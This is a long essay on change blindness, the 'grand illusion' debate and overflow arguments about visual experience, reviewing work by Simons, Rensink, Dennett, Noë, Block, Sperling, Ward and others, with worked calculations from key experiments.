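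### What it would take to show that little is stored

In their 1997 review of the field, Simons and Levin wrote that people do not use the visual detail they experience at any instant to form a stable representation across views. The abstract that Rensink and colleagues published that year made a similar claim. In *Change blindness: past, present, and future*, Simons and Rensink (2005) call the conclusion that representations are sparse or absent "overly strong". They trace it to earlier research on how people combine successive views, and don't mention that they had made similar claims themselves.

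According to Simons and Rensink, anyone who wants to infer from change blindness that the brain stores little of a scene must first rule out four other possibilities:

- **Loss before comparison.** The brain forms a detailed representation, but it fades or something replaces it before the viewer can use it to notice the change.
- **An inaccessible location.** The representation exists in a part of the visual system that the comparison process can't reach. For example, the pathways that guide movement seem to contain information that people can't use to report a change.
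- **An unusable format.** The representation is in a form that the brain can't use to detect changes, although it may serve other purposes.
- **No comparison.** The brain could compare the old and the new state but doesn't, perhaps because time runs out or the task doesn't require it.

In 2005 no study had ruled out all four. Beck and Levin's experiments are evidence that loss does occur, and the 2004 experiments are evidence that people sometimes fail to compare what they remember. Simons and Rensink suggest that tests that require no comparison could help answer the question of format. The dot-grid experiments are tests of this kind, and they count against a fused image but not against the more abstract memories that Hollingworth and Henderson found.

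### Noticing a difference without seeing a change

Simons and Rensink also warn against the opposite mistake of treating a change that people have worked out as one they have seen. Many people fail to notice a building fade out of a photograph over 12 seconds, but realise that it was missing once the original picture returns. They have worked out that the picture is different, possibly with the help of long-term memory, without seeing the building disappear. Long-term memory can hold a great deal, so researchers who count this as seeing a change will overestimate how much the short-term process behind change perception can hold.

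The warning applies to the changes that Hollingworth and Henderson's students noticed in the first experiment. About 93 per cent of the time, they pressed the button when they were looking at the target again or within one eye movement of doing so, on average 5.7 seconds after the change. They presumably remembered the old notepad and realised that the new one was different.

Hollingworth and Henderson say that their results disprove the idea that a person must be attending to an object to detect that it has changed. This is true if realising later that the object changed counts as detection. The results are compatible with Rensink's narrower claim that people see an object change only while attending to it, but they are much harder to reconcile with his claim that attending to an object leaves almost no trace once attention has moved elsewhere.

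### How much detail people keep

The memory tests suggest that people keep far more than the four or so items that fit in working memory. Students chose correctly between two similar objects 80.6 per cent of the time, which means they remembered about 61 per cent of the objects if they guessed on the rest. They had seen 36 pictures and could not know which objects would be tested. If they had looked at ten objects in each picture and were equally likely to remember each one, they would have remembered about 220 objects for up to half an hour. The figure of ten is a guess, and remembering one distinctive feature may have been enough to choose the right object, so 220 is not an estimate of how many complete objects people store.

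Nobody has a good measure of how much visual detail such memories contain. Simons and Rensink mention earlier proposals that people preserve less than a tenth of the information in the incoming image, but say the true amount could be much higher. They call for a clearer definition of "detail" and for tests that don't rely on noticing changes. The 2004 experiments also did not show whether people had remembered the drawings as images or as words, or whether their memories were complete.

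Researchers also know much less about objects that people never look at directly. The students in Hollingworth and Henderson's study could not detect changes to such objects, but the later memory tests covered only objects they had looked at. They may have stored something about the other objects that was too vague to reveal a change but detailed enough to help them choose between two alternatives in a memory test.

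## Whether the richness of seeing is an illusion

People remember more of a scene than fits in working memory, though apparently not in photographic detail. Yet the room around them looks detailed all at once. In the early 1990s several researchers concluded that people are wrong about how much they see, and Noë and colleagues later called this view the grand illusion hypothesis.

### What people would be wrong about

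O'Regan wrote in 1992 that the richness and presence of the visual world "are actually an illusion". In 1995 Susan Blackmore and three colleagues wrote that people believe they see "a complete, dynamic picture of a stable, uniformly detailed, and colourful world". They suggested that the brain may have only a brief retinal image, a very sketchy record of the scene and a mechanism that draws attention to changes. Dennett wrote in 1991 that the visual world seems "uniformly detailed and focussed from the centre out to the boundaries" but isn't (quoted in Clark 2002, *Is Seeing All It Seems?*).

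None of these writers doubts that the world is full of detail. Ludwig, in *Is the Aim of Perception to Provide Accurate Representations?*, separates a "world illusion", in which people misperceive their surroundings, from a "perception illusion", in which they misjudge their own experience. He thinks a large-scale world illusion would undermine the evidence for it, because scientists learned about the limits of the eye by using their eyes. Most writers on the grand illusion mean a perception illusion. For example, a person looking at a full bookshelf would be right that it was full but wrong about how much of it they were experiencing.

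The hypothesis is also narrower than illusionism, which Blackmore (2016) discusses in *Delusions of consciousness*. Illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness itself, the fact that seeing feels like anything, is an illusion. Someone can believe that people experience only three or four books at a time without doubting that they experience those few.

### Hundreds of Marilyns

Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, imagines walking into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees almost at once that the portraits are all the same, but looking at 300 portraits one by one would take 100 seconds at three fixations a second. The eye can't distinguish Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob except near the point of gaze.

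Dennett concludes that the visual system identifies one or a few portraits, gets no sign that the others are different, and labels the whole region "more Marilyns". The brain then represents that there are hundreds of Marilyns without containing hundreds of pictures of her. He compares two ways of storing a coloured image on a computer, one that records a colour for every point and one that records the outline of each region with a single number for its colour. Both can represent a whole region as blue, but only the first repeats the colour for every point.

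Dennett argues that a representation need not share the properties of what it represents. The sentence "The moon goes round the earth" describes continuous motion, but nothing in the sentence moves. For the same reason, he thinks people can learn through introspection what their brains represent but not how their brains represent it.

### Two arguments for the illusion

Noë and colleagues distinguish two arguments that lead from change blindness to the grand illusion. The first depends on the reconstructionist view:

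1. Seeing consists in building a detailed internal model of the scene.
2. Change blindness shows that the brain builds no such model.
3. So people do not see the detail they think they see.

Noë and colleagues reject the first premise. They take change blindness as evidence that seeing does not require a detailed model, so they think the lack of one does not show that people see little. On their view, an animal sees if its visual system lets it explore its surroundings and guide its actions, and experiments are needed to determine whether the system uses a detailed model to do this.

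The second argument doesn't define seeing as model-building. It starts from what an experience needs in the brain:

1. An experience can present the surroundings in rich detail only if the brain represents them in rich detail.
2. Change blindness shows that the brain lacks such representations.
3. So visual experience is not richly detailed.
4. It seems to people that their visual experience is richly detailed.
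5. So people are wrong about their own experience.

Noë and colleagues reject the first and fourth premises. They object to the first on the grounds that seeing takes time. Someone who looks around a kitchen for ten seconds sees the tap, the kettle and the calendar, although no single fixation takes in all three. What a person sees is therefore not limited to what one fixation takes in.

This reply works for what people see over ten seconds, but the argument can also be about what they experience at one moment. Clark thinks the idea of a grand illusion may depend on treating experience as a momentary inner state with no past or future. If a defender of the hypothesis asks only about a single moment, Noë and colleagues have to say either that the question makes no sense or that experience at that moment is fairly sparse.

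Dreams present a different difficulty for them. Revonsuo (1998), in *Visual perception and subjective visual awareness*, points out that people have visual experiences in dreams without exploring any scene, and concludes that the brain alone produces such experiences. If so, the detail in a dream must depend on something in the brain. But this doesn't show that the brain needs a separate representation for each detail, which the first premise appears to require.

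Dennett's wallpaper example is another reason to doubt the first premise. If the brain can represent hundreds of Marilyns with one good view and a label, it may not need a detailed picture of the wall to produce the experience of a wall full of them. The second premise is also harder to defend than it was in 2000. People who miss changes often remember a lot about the objects they looked at, and the change blindness experiments never measured representations that last only a fraction of a second.

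### Is everyone a theorist?

The wallpaper also makes it hard to say what the visitor is wrong about. The visitor correctly believes that there are hundreds of Marilyns on the wall, and Dennett agrees that the visitor is, in one sense, seeing hundreds of Marilyns. He also sees no difference between something really seeming pink to someone and that person sincerely judging that it seems pink. On that view, a visitor who sincerely judges that the wall seems full of Marilyns can hardly be wrong about how it seems.

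The visitor could still be wrong about what is going on in their brain, and Dennett argued in 1998 that the mistake is of this kind. Noë and colleagues report that he called it "a theorist's illusion" but added that everyone turns out to be a theorist. He thinks ordinary people tacitly assume that the detail they experience must be stored in their heads, which would explain why change blindness surprises them.

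Noë and colleagues deny that people have any such theory. Seeing a tree leads people to form beliefs about the tree, not about brain states. If asked where the detail seems to be, they will say it is in the world, "which is where, in fact, it is". Replying to an earlier article by the same three authors, Byrne (1998) argued in *Dennett versus Gibson* that they had misread some of Dennett's discussion of filling-in, and that their case against the representational view of vision was also flawed. Even if Dennett's position is more subtle, he still needs evidence that ordinary people believe in detailed pictures in the head. Their surprise at change blindness would be evidence only if nothing else explained it equally well.

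### How a view seems to someone who is looking at it

Noë and colleagues also reject the fourth premise, that people take their experience to be richly detailed. They point out that anyone who holds their gaze still finds things near the edge of their vision harder to make out. They think people can see *that* the world is equally detailed everywhere without seeing all the detail equally clearly. According to Noë and O'Regan, it seems to people that all the detail is in the world now, but it doesn't seem to them that all of it is in their consciousness now.

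It is hard to describe how the edge of the visual field looks. The physicist Ernst Mach tried to draw his own visual field and let the picture fade to white at the borders. Noë and colleagues object that things at the edge look indistinct, not white.

Ludwig argues that people's behaviour shows they don't believe they have a sharp picture of everything in front of them. Someone who wants to know what an object looks like will turn toward it, even if it is already in view, and may walk closer. They would have no reason to do this if they thought they already saw it sharply. Ludwig also argues that low resolution is not the same as error. A road map that leaves out small bends does not represent the road as straight, and someone who can see blades of grass at their feet but only green further off doesn't conclude that the far end of the field is smooth. The visitor in Dennett's room also knows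 that they haven't made out every portrait in detail.

This is good evidence that people know their vision is less clear away from the centre of gaze, but not that they know how much less clear it is. In a demonstration Clark describes, Dennett asks someone to look at his nose while he slowly brings in playing cards from either side. People are surprised at how far in the cards have to come before they can name the colour. A person can turn to get a better view of a card and still be wrong about whether they could already see its colour.

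In a reading experiment that Clark also describes, a computer tracks the reader's eyes and shows about 18 characters of proper text around the point of gaze, most of them to the right, while filling the rest of the page with junk. Readers report seeing an ordinary, stable page of text. In *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, Tye writes that the psychologist who designed one such experiment tried it on himself and thought the equipment had broken down.

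These readers are wrong about the page, though they would be right about almost any other page. They are also wrong about their experience if they would claim to see which letters are further along the line while looking elsewhere, but not if they would say only that there are words there. Ludwig's examples suggest that few people would claim to see the letters of a whole page this way, but the playing cards suggest that people do make smaller mistakes of this kind.

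### Expecting to notice changes

The clearest evidence that people misjudge what they would notice comes from studies of their predictions. In a 2000 study, Levin, Simons and two colleagues described change blindness experiments to people who had not taken part in them. According to Cohen's *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, these people saw still pictures from the experiments with the changes pointed out, and predicted whether they would have noticed them. A far higher share predicted they would notice the changes than had actually noticed them in the experiments. Levin and colleagues called this overconfidence "change blindness blindness".

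Learning about the effect does not remove the overconfidence. Cohen cites an experiment by Scholl, Simons and Levin in which people accepted that they were prone to change blindness but still underestimated how prone they were. In another of Scholl's experiments, some people who finally found a change insisted that it had begun only just before they spotted it.

Dennett could say that these people expect to notice changes because they think they have a detailed picture of the scene in their heads. Noë and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. People are astonished because they think they ought to notice what happens in front of their eyes, which is also why a good magician astonishes them. Noë and O'Regan add that people pay little attention to how they see, just as dancers pay little attention to the small adjustments they make as they move. They compare learning about change blindness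 to finding out how hard it is to type with a splint on one's little finger.

Cohen explains why people would come to expect this even if they had no view about their brains. In everyday life, they notice many changes and never find out about most of the ones they miss. Suppose 100 fairly large changes happen around someone in a day. They notice 60 and never learn of the other 40, so as far as they know, there were 60 changes and they noticed every one. Cohen finds the same confidence in the law. Juries give a lot of weight to eyewitnesses, and American rules of evidence allow a court to hear a second-hand report of what someone said while watching an event.

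In *Change blindness blindness*, Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) tested whether people understand how much it helps to look for a change. Participants missed more changes when they weren't looking for them, especially in complex scenes. Yet people predicted they would do equally well either way. They seem to underestimate the role of intention, which has more to do with attention than with how much detail their experience contains.

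Levin and colleagues also found that people overestimate their ability to notice changes even when a long delay separates the two views. Nobody thinks they keep having the first visual experience throughout such a delay, so the mistake there must at least partly concern memory or attention. With a short blank, a mistaken belief about the richness of experience might still contribute, but people's predictions alone can't show that it does.

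Ludwig argues that overestimating one's ability to notice changes is not a mistake about experience. Noticing a change requires remembering an earlier experience and comparing it with the present one. Someone can overestimate how well they will do this and still be right that they are experiencing a detailed scene.

### Cohen's three tests

Cohen argues that a belief can count as the grand illusion only if it is false, ordinary people hold it, and change blindness or inattentional blindness disproves it. He applies these three tests to the beliefs that other writers seem to have in mind, and to one of his own.

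| Belief | Is it false? | Do ordinary people hold it? | Does the evidence disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is rich in detail | No | Not in dispute | No |
| The brain's visual representations are rich in detail | Probably not | No | No |
| The visual system uses representations | No | No | No |
| People notice large things that happen in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last belief passes all three tests, and Cohen calls the discovery that it is wrong a "banal surprise". He compares it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. People learn from the illusion that they sometimes misjudge length, but nobody calls it a grand illusion about vision.

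On the second and third beliefs, Cohen goes further than Noë and colleagues. They agree that ordinary people have no beliefs about representations, but they think change blindness counts against detailed representations. Cohen points out that linguists have proposed silent elements in the mental structure of sentences and have kept them even though speakers can't report them. Visual scientists could reason the same way about details that viewers can't report. He also mentions a patient with motion blindness, who can see where things are without seeing them move. A visual system can therefore represent where something is without registering that its position has changed.

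But Cohen leaves out a belief that many defenders of the hypothesis have in mind. Ordinary people could easily believe "I am seeing all these books clearly right now," which is a belief about experience and requires no view about representations. It would be false if they were clearly seeing only the few books they were attending to. The question then is whether the unattended books were part of the experience.

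### Whether viewers experienced the missed railing

Tye argues that visual experience is rich, meaning that it typically contains more information than a person can turn into beliefs. He answers O'Regan's comparison with the refrigerator light by saying that when the railing moves in the flickering photograph, it may look to the viewer as if it is in one place and then in another, without the viewer noticing the difference. It is still true that the viewer "sees no difference", because people normally use those words for someone who fails to see *that* there is a difference.

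Tye's explanation fits the flicker results as well as O'Regan's does. Viewers would miss the shift in the unattended railing if they never experienced the railing, or if they experienced it in both positions but did not compare them. Tye's main evidence that people experience more than they notice is a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people rows of letters and waited until the letters had gone to tell them which row to report.

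Ludwig supports the rich view by describing his own experience. When he concentrates on the words on his computer screen, the rest of his visual field doesn't disappear, as it would if attention worked like tunnel vision. This is a good objection to the claim that people see nothing outside attention, but it doesn't show how much they see there. A defender of the grand illusion will say that Ludwig's impression of a full visual field is exactly what is in question.

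Clark considers a related proposal, that people briefly experience a great deal and immediately forget nearly all of it. He doubts that someone could consciously see a person in a gorilla suit in plain view for up to nine seconds and then forget them. He also thinks it is unclear how seeing something and immediately forgetting it differs from not seeing it. These objections are weaker against Tye's account, because his viewer may remember the railing but not compare its two positions.

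### Seeing for the sake of choosing

In 1997 Clark himself described the visual scene as a kind of subjective illusion. By 2002 he thought that people were right about how much detail they could access, and he explained the impression of richness as a sense of being ready to use that detail. He compared it to the feeling of knowing a lot about pulp detective novels. The person doesn't have all the plots in mind at once, but knows they can recall almost any of them when needed.

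Clark links conscious vision more closely to reasoning and deliberate choice than to fine control of movement. He cites an experiment in which people pointed accurately at a target that had jumped slightly, without noticing the jump. He also describes a patient, D.F., who says she has no visual experience of the shape or orientation of objects but can turn a letter the right way to post it through a slot. Clark concludes that conscious vision presents the world in a form suited to choosing actions using reason and memory, while largely separate processes guide the hand.

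A card trick illustrates the kind of information Clark has in mind. The viewer silently picks one of six face cards on a screen. The cards vanish, five cards appear, and the chosen card is missing. All five are new cards of the same general type. Clark thinks the viewer took in only something like "lots of royal cards including my king of hearts", and so didn't notice that the others had changed too.

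The viewer may have experienced more than they remembered. They may have seen the queen of clubs clearly but had no reason to remember it. The comparison with detective novels also leaves out the visual experience of seeing a room, which knowing many plots doesn't involve. O'Regan and Noë try to explain this kind of difference with their account of sensory access. Clark accepts much of that account but thinks it ties experience too closely to exact eye movements.

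His examples also weaken one argument for rich experience. Tye and Cohen both point out that changes people don't report can still affect them, for instance by making their eyes linger. This is good evidence that the visual system represents the detail. But D.F.'s hand responds to an orientation she says she does not see, so a response to a detail doesn't prove that the person experienced it.

### Which versions survive

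In his 1998 commentary, O'Regan replied to Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, who had objected that his use of the word "illusion" seemed to assume that visual experience is like a picture. He agreed that people could misread the word that way, but defended it as more of a literary device, meant to shock people into realising that vision is not what they think it is.

People expect to notice changes that they would miss. This version of the hypothesis has the best evidence, but it concerns the ability to notice changes, and people could be wrong about that ability whether their experience is rich or sparse. They also seem to overestimate how well they see things to the side, though the size of that mistake depends on what they can actually see there.

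Some versions of the claim that rich seeing is an illusion misdescribe what people believe. They say that everybody thinks they have a sharp snapshot of the scene, or a detailed copy of it in the brain. People turn and move closer to see better, which counts against their believing they have a snapshot. The main evidence that they believe they have a copy is their surprise at change blindness, and Cohen can explain that surprise without assuming the belief.

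The remaining version is that people experience only what they attend to and wrongly believe that they experience more. It doesn't require them to have any theory about the brain, so the objections to Dennett's "theorist's illusion" don't refute it. But change blindness can't confirm it, because a viewer who experienced the railing in both places could miss the shift just as easily as one who never experienced the railing at all.

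## How much is experienced beyond what is reported

Researchers have tried in several ways to find out whether people experience more than they can report. One of the earliest was Sperling's experiment with letters, which Tye relies on.

### One row out of three

People who were briefly shown a card of letters in experiments had long insisted that they saw more letters than they could remember afterwards. Sperling (1960) pointed out in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* that asking them what they saw requires them to report what they have forgotten as well as what they remember.

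George Sperling showed five trained observers cards of letters for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to write down all the letters, they got about 4.3 right on average, however many more the card held. Showing the card for half a second instead made no real difference.

Sperling then borrowed a method from school examinations. An examiner can estimate how much a student knows from a few questions, as long as the student can't predict them. Sperling sounded a high, middle or low tone just after the card had vanished, to tell the observer which row to write down. The largest cards had three rows of four letters and digits, and observers got about 76 per cent of the chosen row right, or three symbols out of four. Since they didn't know which row he would ask for, they must have had about as many available from each of the others. If *N* is the number of symbols on the card and *p*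 the share of the chosen row that people get right, the number available is

*N* × *p* = 12 × 0.76 = 9.1.

| When the tone sounded | Share of the row correct | Symbols available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the card appeared | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the card vanished | 76% | 9.1 |
| One second later | 38% | 4.6 |
| No tone, whole card reported | – | 4.3 |

The extra symbols, held in iconic memory, were gone within about a second.

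Some observers tried to guess which tone was coming and prepared for that row, but this can't explain the high estimate. Someone who memorised only the top row would get four symbols right a third of the time and none otherwise. The formula would then give 12 × ⅓, or four symbols, about as many as people get right when they report the whole card.

### A cue between two displays

*Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, by Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme, applied the same idea to change detection. In their 2003 experiments, people saw a display of rectangles, then a blank screen for 1.6 seconds, then a second display in which one rectangle might have a different orientation. People were much better at detecting the change if a cue during the blank interval marked where it might happen. The cue helped at any point in the interval, but not once the second display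 had appeared.

Like Sperling's tone, the cue lets researchers estimate how many items people have available. Suppose there are ten rectangles, and people catch 80 per cent of changes to a cued rectangle but also report a change in 10 per cent of trials with no change. The formula that Zheng and colleagues used for working memory gives 10 × (0.8 − 0.1), or seven rectangles. Landman and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their actual results. They inferred that people start with a large representation of the first display and that the second display overwrites it.

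This store seems to last longer than Sperling's. It also survived a shift of attention, since people did just as well when a first cue marked the wrong rectangle and a second then marked the right one. Rensink, by contrast, holds that unattended items have no lasting representation.

The finding that a late cue doesn't help is harder to reconcile with Hollingworth's experiment, in which marking an object after it had changed did help people notice more changes. The materials may explain the difference, since a particular notepad in a scene is easier to remember than one rectangle among many similar ones.

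### The argument for overflow

In 2007 the philosopher Ned Block used results like these to argue that people experience more than they can hold in working memory and report. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it, from access consciousness, which covers information the person can use in reasoning, planning and speech. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* sets out how the argument applies to Sperling's task:

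1. People say that they saw all the letters.
2. They can report most of any row, so information about nearly all the letters was available.
3. They can report only a few letters in total, because access has a small capacity.
4. So they experienced all the letters but could access only some of them.

The second and third steps rest on measurements, but the conclusion also needs the first step to be true. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, describes Block as arguing that the balance of evidence favours identifying experience with states that are not themselves cognitive. Block doesn't offer a proof of this. If he is right, it would be a problem for theories on which a state is conscious only if the person has a thought about being in it, and Brown defends such a theory.

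The strength of the overflow claim depends on what "access" means. Sperling's observers had access to every row in the sense that they could have reported any one of them, but not in the sense of holding all the rows in working memory at once. If access means having something in working memory now, overflow is a fairly modest claim. The claim that people experience things no cue could ever help them report is much bolder, and Sperling's results don't support it, because the evidence that the letters were available comes from his observers' reports.

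### Some letter or other

Defenders of the sparse view can accept all of Sperling's measurements and still doubt that the observer experienced twelve particular letters before the tone sounded. Perhaps the observer experienced three rows of letters without experiencing any letter as an F or a K. In that case, the tone drew attention to one row while a trace of it lasted, and the observer then experienced its four letters as particular letters. *More than words* (Hirschhorn and Mudrik, 2024) describes a similar reply and the suggestion that people process the other letters without experiencing them.

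*Downgraded phenomenology* (Ward, 2018) cites a 2013 experiment by Sergent and colleagues suggesting that a cue presented after something has disappeared can make people aware of it for the first time. If so, the observer's specific experience of the row may have begun with the tone, even though the card had already gone.

Ward also doubts that people's impression of having seen every letter is good evidence. Sperling didn't measure that impression, and in another experiment people mistook letter-like symbols for real letters when real ones surrounded them. If they had experienced each shape accurately, they should have noticed the fakes. A defender of rich experience could answer that they experienced a full set of letters but were wrong about a few. On that view, their experience was still detailed, but some of the detail came from expectation.

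### Seeing a crowd without its members

The sparse view has to explain why the unattended letters don't look blank. One answer is that the visual system represents groups of things by summary statistics, such as their average size or the range of their colours. Circles with diameters of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 centimetres have an average diameter of 4 centimetres, and so do many other sets of circles. Someone who knows only the average knows something about the whole set but can't say how big any one circle is.

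The psychologist Michael Cohen (not the Cohen who proposed three tests for the grand illusion) took this approach with Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher in 2016. Abid (2019) explains in *Deflating inflation* that they appeal to representations that give a single description of a whole group. A person looking at a bookshelf could see three or four books in detail and the rest as a mass of upright, mostly dark spines. The whole shelf would contribute to the experience, but most books would be experienced without a definite colour. Such a summary resembles Dennett's label "more Marilyns", but it can include a good deal about how the region looks.

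Bronfman and three colleagues tried to show in 2014 that people experience the individual items too. Their participants saw rows of coloured letters and memorised the letters in one row. They could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, without getting worse at remembering the letters. Bronfman and colleagues took this as evidence that people experience colours outside the row they are attending to. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that judging the variety of the colours requires experiencing the individual colours.

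Ward and two colleagues tested that assumption by shuffling the colours in the unattended rows partway through a trial. Each shuffle changed the colours of 18 letters. In two experiments with 12 participants each, nobody noticed any change in the 192 trials with a shuffle, which Ward counts as 3,456 missed changes. Participants could still judge how varied the colours were.

This fits the view that participants saw only the variety of the colours, which shuffling doesn't change. But as with other change blindness results, participants might have experienced every colour and compared only the general look of the rows, and Ward concedes that the experiment can't strictly rule this out. The study does show that judging variety correctly is poor evidence of having experienced each colour. In *No watershed for overflow* (2016), the philosopher Ian Phillips also disputes that Bronfman and colleagues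 had found compelling evidence for overflow.

### Taking the colour out of the periphery

Looking at letters on a card is very different from ordinary seeing. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested how much colour people notice when they look around freely. Their 160 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that showed 360-degree film of real scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street dance. Their only task was to explore.

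In the last of five 20-second scenes, everything was in colour for the first seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the colour faded except around where the participant was looking, and the surroundings stayed grey for the final eight. The headset tracked the participant's eyes, so the coloured area moved with them. The experimenters then asked four questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether the colours had been different. Finally, they showed the effect again and asked whether the participant had noticed it before. Only people who answered no to every question counted as having missed it.

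| Radius of the area with colour | Share who missed the loss of colour |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field. So nearly a third of the people in that group looked around an almost entirely grey world for eight seconds without noticing. Everyone could see the grey surroundings when the experimenters pointed them out, so the eye's limits don't explain why they missed it.

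In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour and pressed a button when they saw it. Attention helped a great deal, but they still failed to detect the loss reliably when the coloured area reached about 37.5 degrees from the point of gaze.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the impression of a colourful visual world is largely wrong. But seven in ten people noticed the missing colour when the coloured area was smallest, so colour well away from the point of gaze does make a difference to most people. The experiment also tested whether people notice that colour is missing, which is not quite the same as testing whether they experience it when it is there. Someone might normally experience green trees at the edge of view, then experience grey ones for eight seconds without realising that anything had changed.

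The researchers acknowledge that participants might have been aware of the grey but forgotten it or been unable to report it. They think this unlikely because the loss of colour was so large and lasted so long. I also expect that a person who clearly experienced a grey street would remember it a few seconds later, but the experiment didn't test this assumption about memory.

If people experienced little colour at the edge, something else must have made the scene feel colourful to them. The brain may fill in colours it has already learned. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, 2026) have since linked memory of a scene to awareness of colour in the periphery. Discover magazine reports another suggestion, from later work by Cohen and Rubenstein, that the brain combines the colours it samples in successive glances. This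 would fit Noë's view that seeing takes time, but it would also mean that any single moment of experience is less colourful than it seems.

### The gorilla and the blue letter

In the best-known experiment on inattentional blindness (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a film of basketball players and counted the passes made by those in white. A woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for about five seconds. Around half the viewers didn't report her.

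Inattentional blindness can't be explained by a failure of comparison, as change blindness can, because viewers don't have to compare the gorilla with anything to notice it. But they may have seen the gorilla and forgotten it by the time anyone asks, and asking them beforehand to report anything unexpected immediately would make them look out for it.

Ward and Brian Scholl found a way around this. Their participants counted how often white letters crossed the middle of a screen. In one trial a dark red cross drifted past, and many people missed it. The experimenters then told everyone about the cross and asked them to press a key as soon as they saw anything else unexpected. The cross came back several times, so people learned to look for it. In the final trial, half the participants saw the cross again and half saw a blue letter E moving the other way. More people missed the E than the cross,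 even though they were ready to report unexpected objects immediately.

Ward concludes that people failed to perceive the E, and didn't just forget it. The result does make slow forgetting an unlikely explanation, but a defender of overflow can still say that people experienced the E and the experience never reached the processes that decide to press a key.

Ward thinks this answer saves rich experience only by making it useless, and that rich experience of that kind isn't worth defending. People who miss the E can't name its colour, pick it out of a line-up or say that anything happened. She imagines a driver who hits a child in the road. On the sparse view, he didn't see the child because his attention was elsewhere. On the rich view, he may have seen the child in full detail and driven on because the detail never got into memory.

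The example shows how odd some versions of the rich view are, but an experience could exist without being useful. Ward assumes that experience should have a function. Block doesn't take this for granted, which is partly why he separates experience from access. Ward's criticism also works better against the blue E than against Sperling's unreported letters. The letters were of some use, since the observer could have reported them if cued by a tone within a fraction of a second, and nobody has found a comparable use for the blue E.

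### People who say they noticed nothing

The usual evidence for inattentional blindness is that people say no when asked whether they noticed anything unusual. They might have seen nothing, or they might have seen something faint and not trusted it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in five online experiments with about 25,000 people.

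In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Sixty-eight of the 107 (63.6 per cent) chose correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

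Some of the later experiments also included people who saw no extra object but answered the same questions. Their answers show how often people say yes when there is nothing to notice. Nartker and colleagues analysed them with signal detection theory, which assumes that everyone gets some evidence of an object, usually stronger when there is one, and says yes if the evidence passes a level they have set. If *H* is the share of people who say yes when there is an object and *F* the share who say yes when there isn't, then

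*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, *d*′, is zero for people who can't tell the two situations apart. A positive bias, *c*, means people are reluctant to say yes.

In the fifth experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display. For some of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the display for five seconds. Some 71 per cent of those shown the shape said yes, as did 7.2 per cent of the others, which a small standard correction raises to 7.3 per cent. The *z* values are then 0.55 and −1.45, so *d*′ is 2.0 and *c* is 0.45. With the same sensitivity but no reluctance to say yes, about 84 per cent would have said yes when there was a shape and 16 per cent when there wasn't.

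Whether this counts as reluctance depends on the model. Suppose instead that people either see the shape or see nothing. If about 69 per cent saw it, and 7 per cent of the others said yes by mistake, the totals would be the same without anyone being reluctant to report what they saw. The follow-up questions matter because, under this second model, people who correctly say they saw nothing should do no better than chance on them.

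In the fifth experiment, 2,339 people were shown the shape and said they had noticed nothing, yet they did slightly better than chance on two questions about it. Converting the published *d*′ values gives about 52 per cent correct for its colour and 55 per cent for whether it was a circle or a triangle. They did no better than chance on which side it had been. With so many people, such small differences from 50 per cent are reliable, but they don't show clear knowledge of an object that was on the screen for five seconds.

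### The reviewers' reading

In comments the journal published with the paper, one reviewer thought the results supported a modest conclusion, that simple yes-or-no questions overstate inattentional blindness by up to about 8 percentage points. In the first experiment, 39 of the people who said they hadn't noticed the line got its side wrong. If they were guessing, about another 39 probably guessed right, which leaves 29 who knew. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line reduces the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent.

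| Experiment | Said they noticed nothing | After the reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: side of a line | 28.6% | 20.9% |
| 2: colour of a line | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| 3: side of a line | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| 5: colour of a moving shape | 29.0% | 27.6% |
| 5: type of moving shape | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The fourth experiment gave a larger correction for colour, but it had a flaw. The extra object was black or white, like the squares people were watching. People more often missed an object in the colour they were ignoring, so someone who had seen nothing could work out which colour was more likely.

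Nartker and colleagues reject the correction because it sorts everyone into those who saw and those who didn't. A score of 70 per cent over many trials could come from someone who sees clearly on 40 per cent of them and guesses on the rest, or from someone who has weak, sometimes misleading evidence on every trial. The researchers favour the second explanation, in which inattention degrades awareness without removing it.

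The third experiment asked people how sure they were. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance at judging which side the line had been on, with a *d*′ of 0.34, or roughly 60 per cent correct. The reviewer was suspicious of 18 of them who were also highly confident about the side, and who may have misread the scale. Fourteen of those 18 were right about the side, and the reviewer thought the effect would probably disappear without those 14.

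Removing only the people who were right would lower the score whatever the others knew. A fairer test would remove all 18. By a rough calculation from the published figure, about 58 per cent of the remaining 186 would be correct, so the effect would be smaller and less certain but might not disappear. The authors also argue that the two answers are consistent, because the evidence on each side can be too weak for someone to think they noticed a line, yet clearly stronger on the left than on the right.

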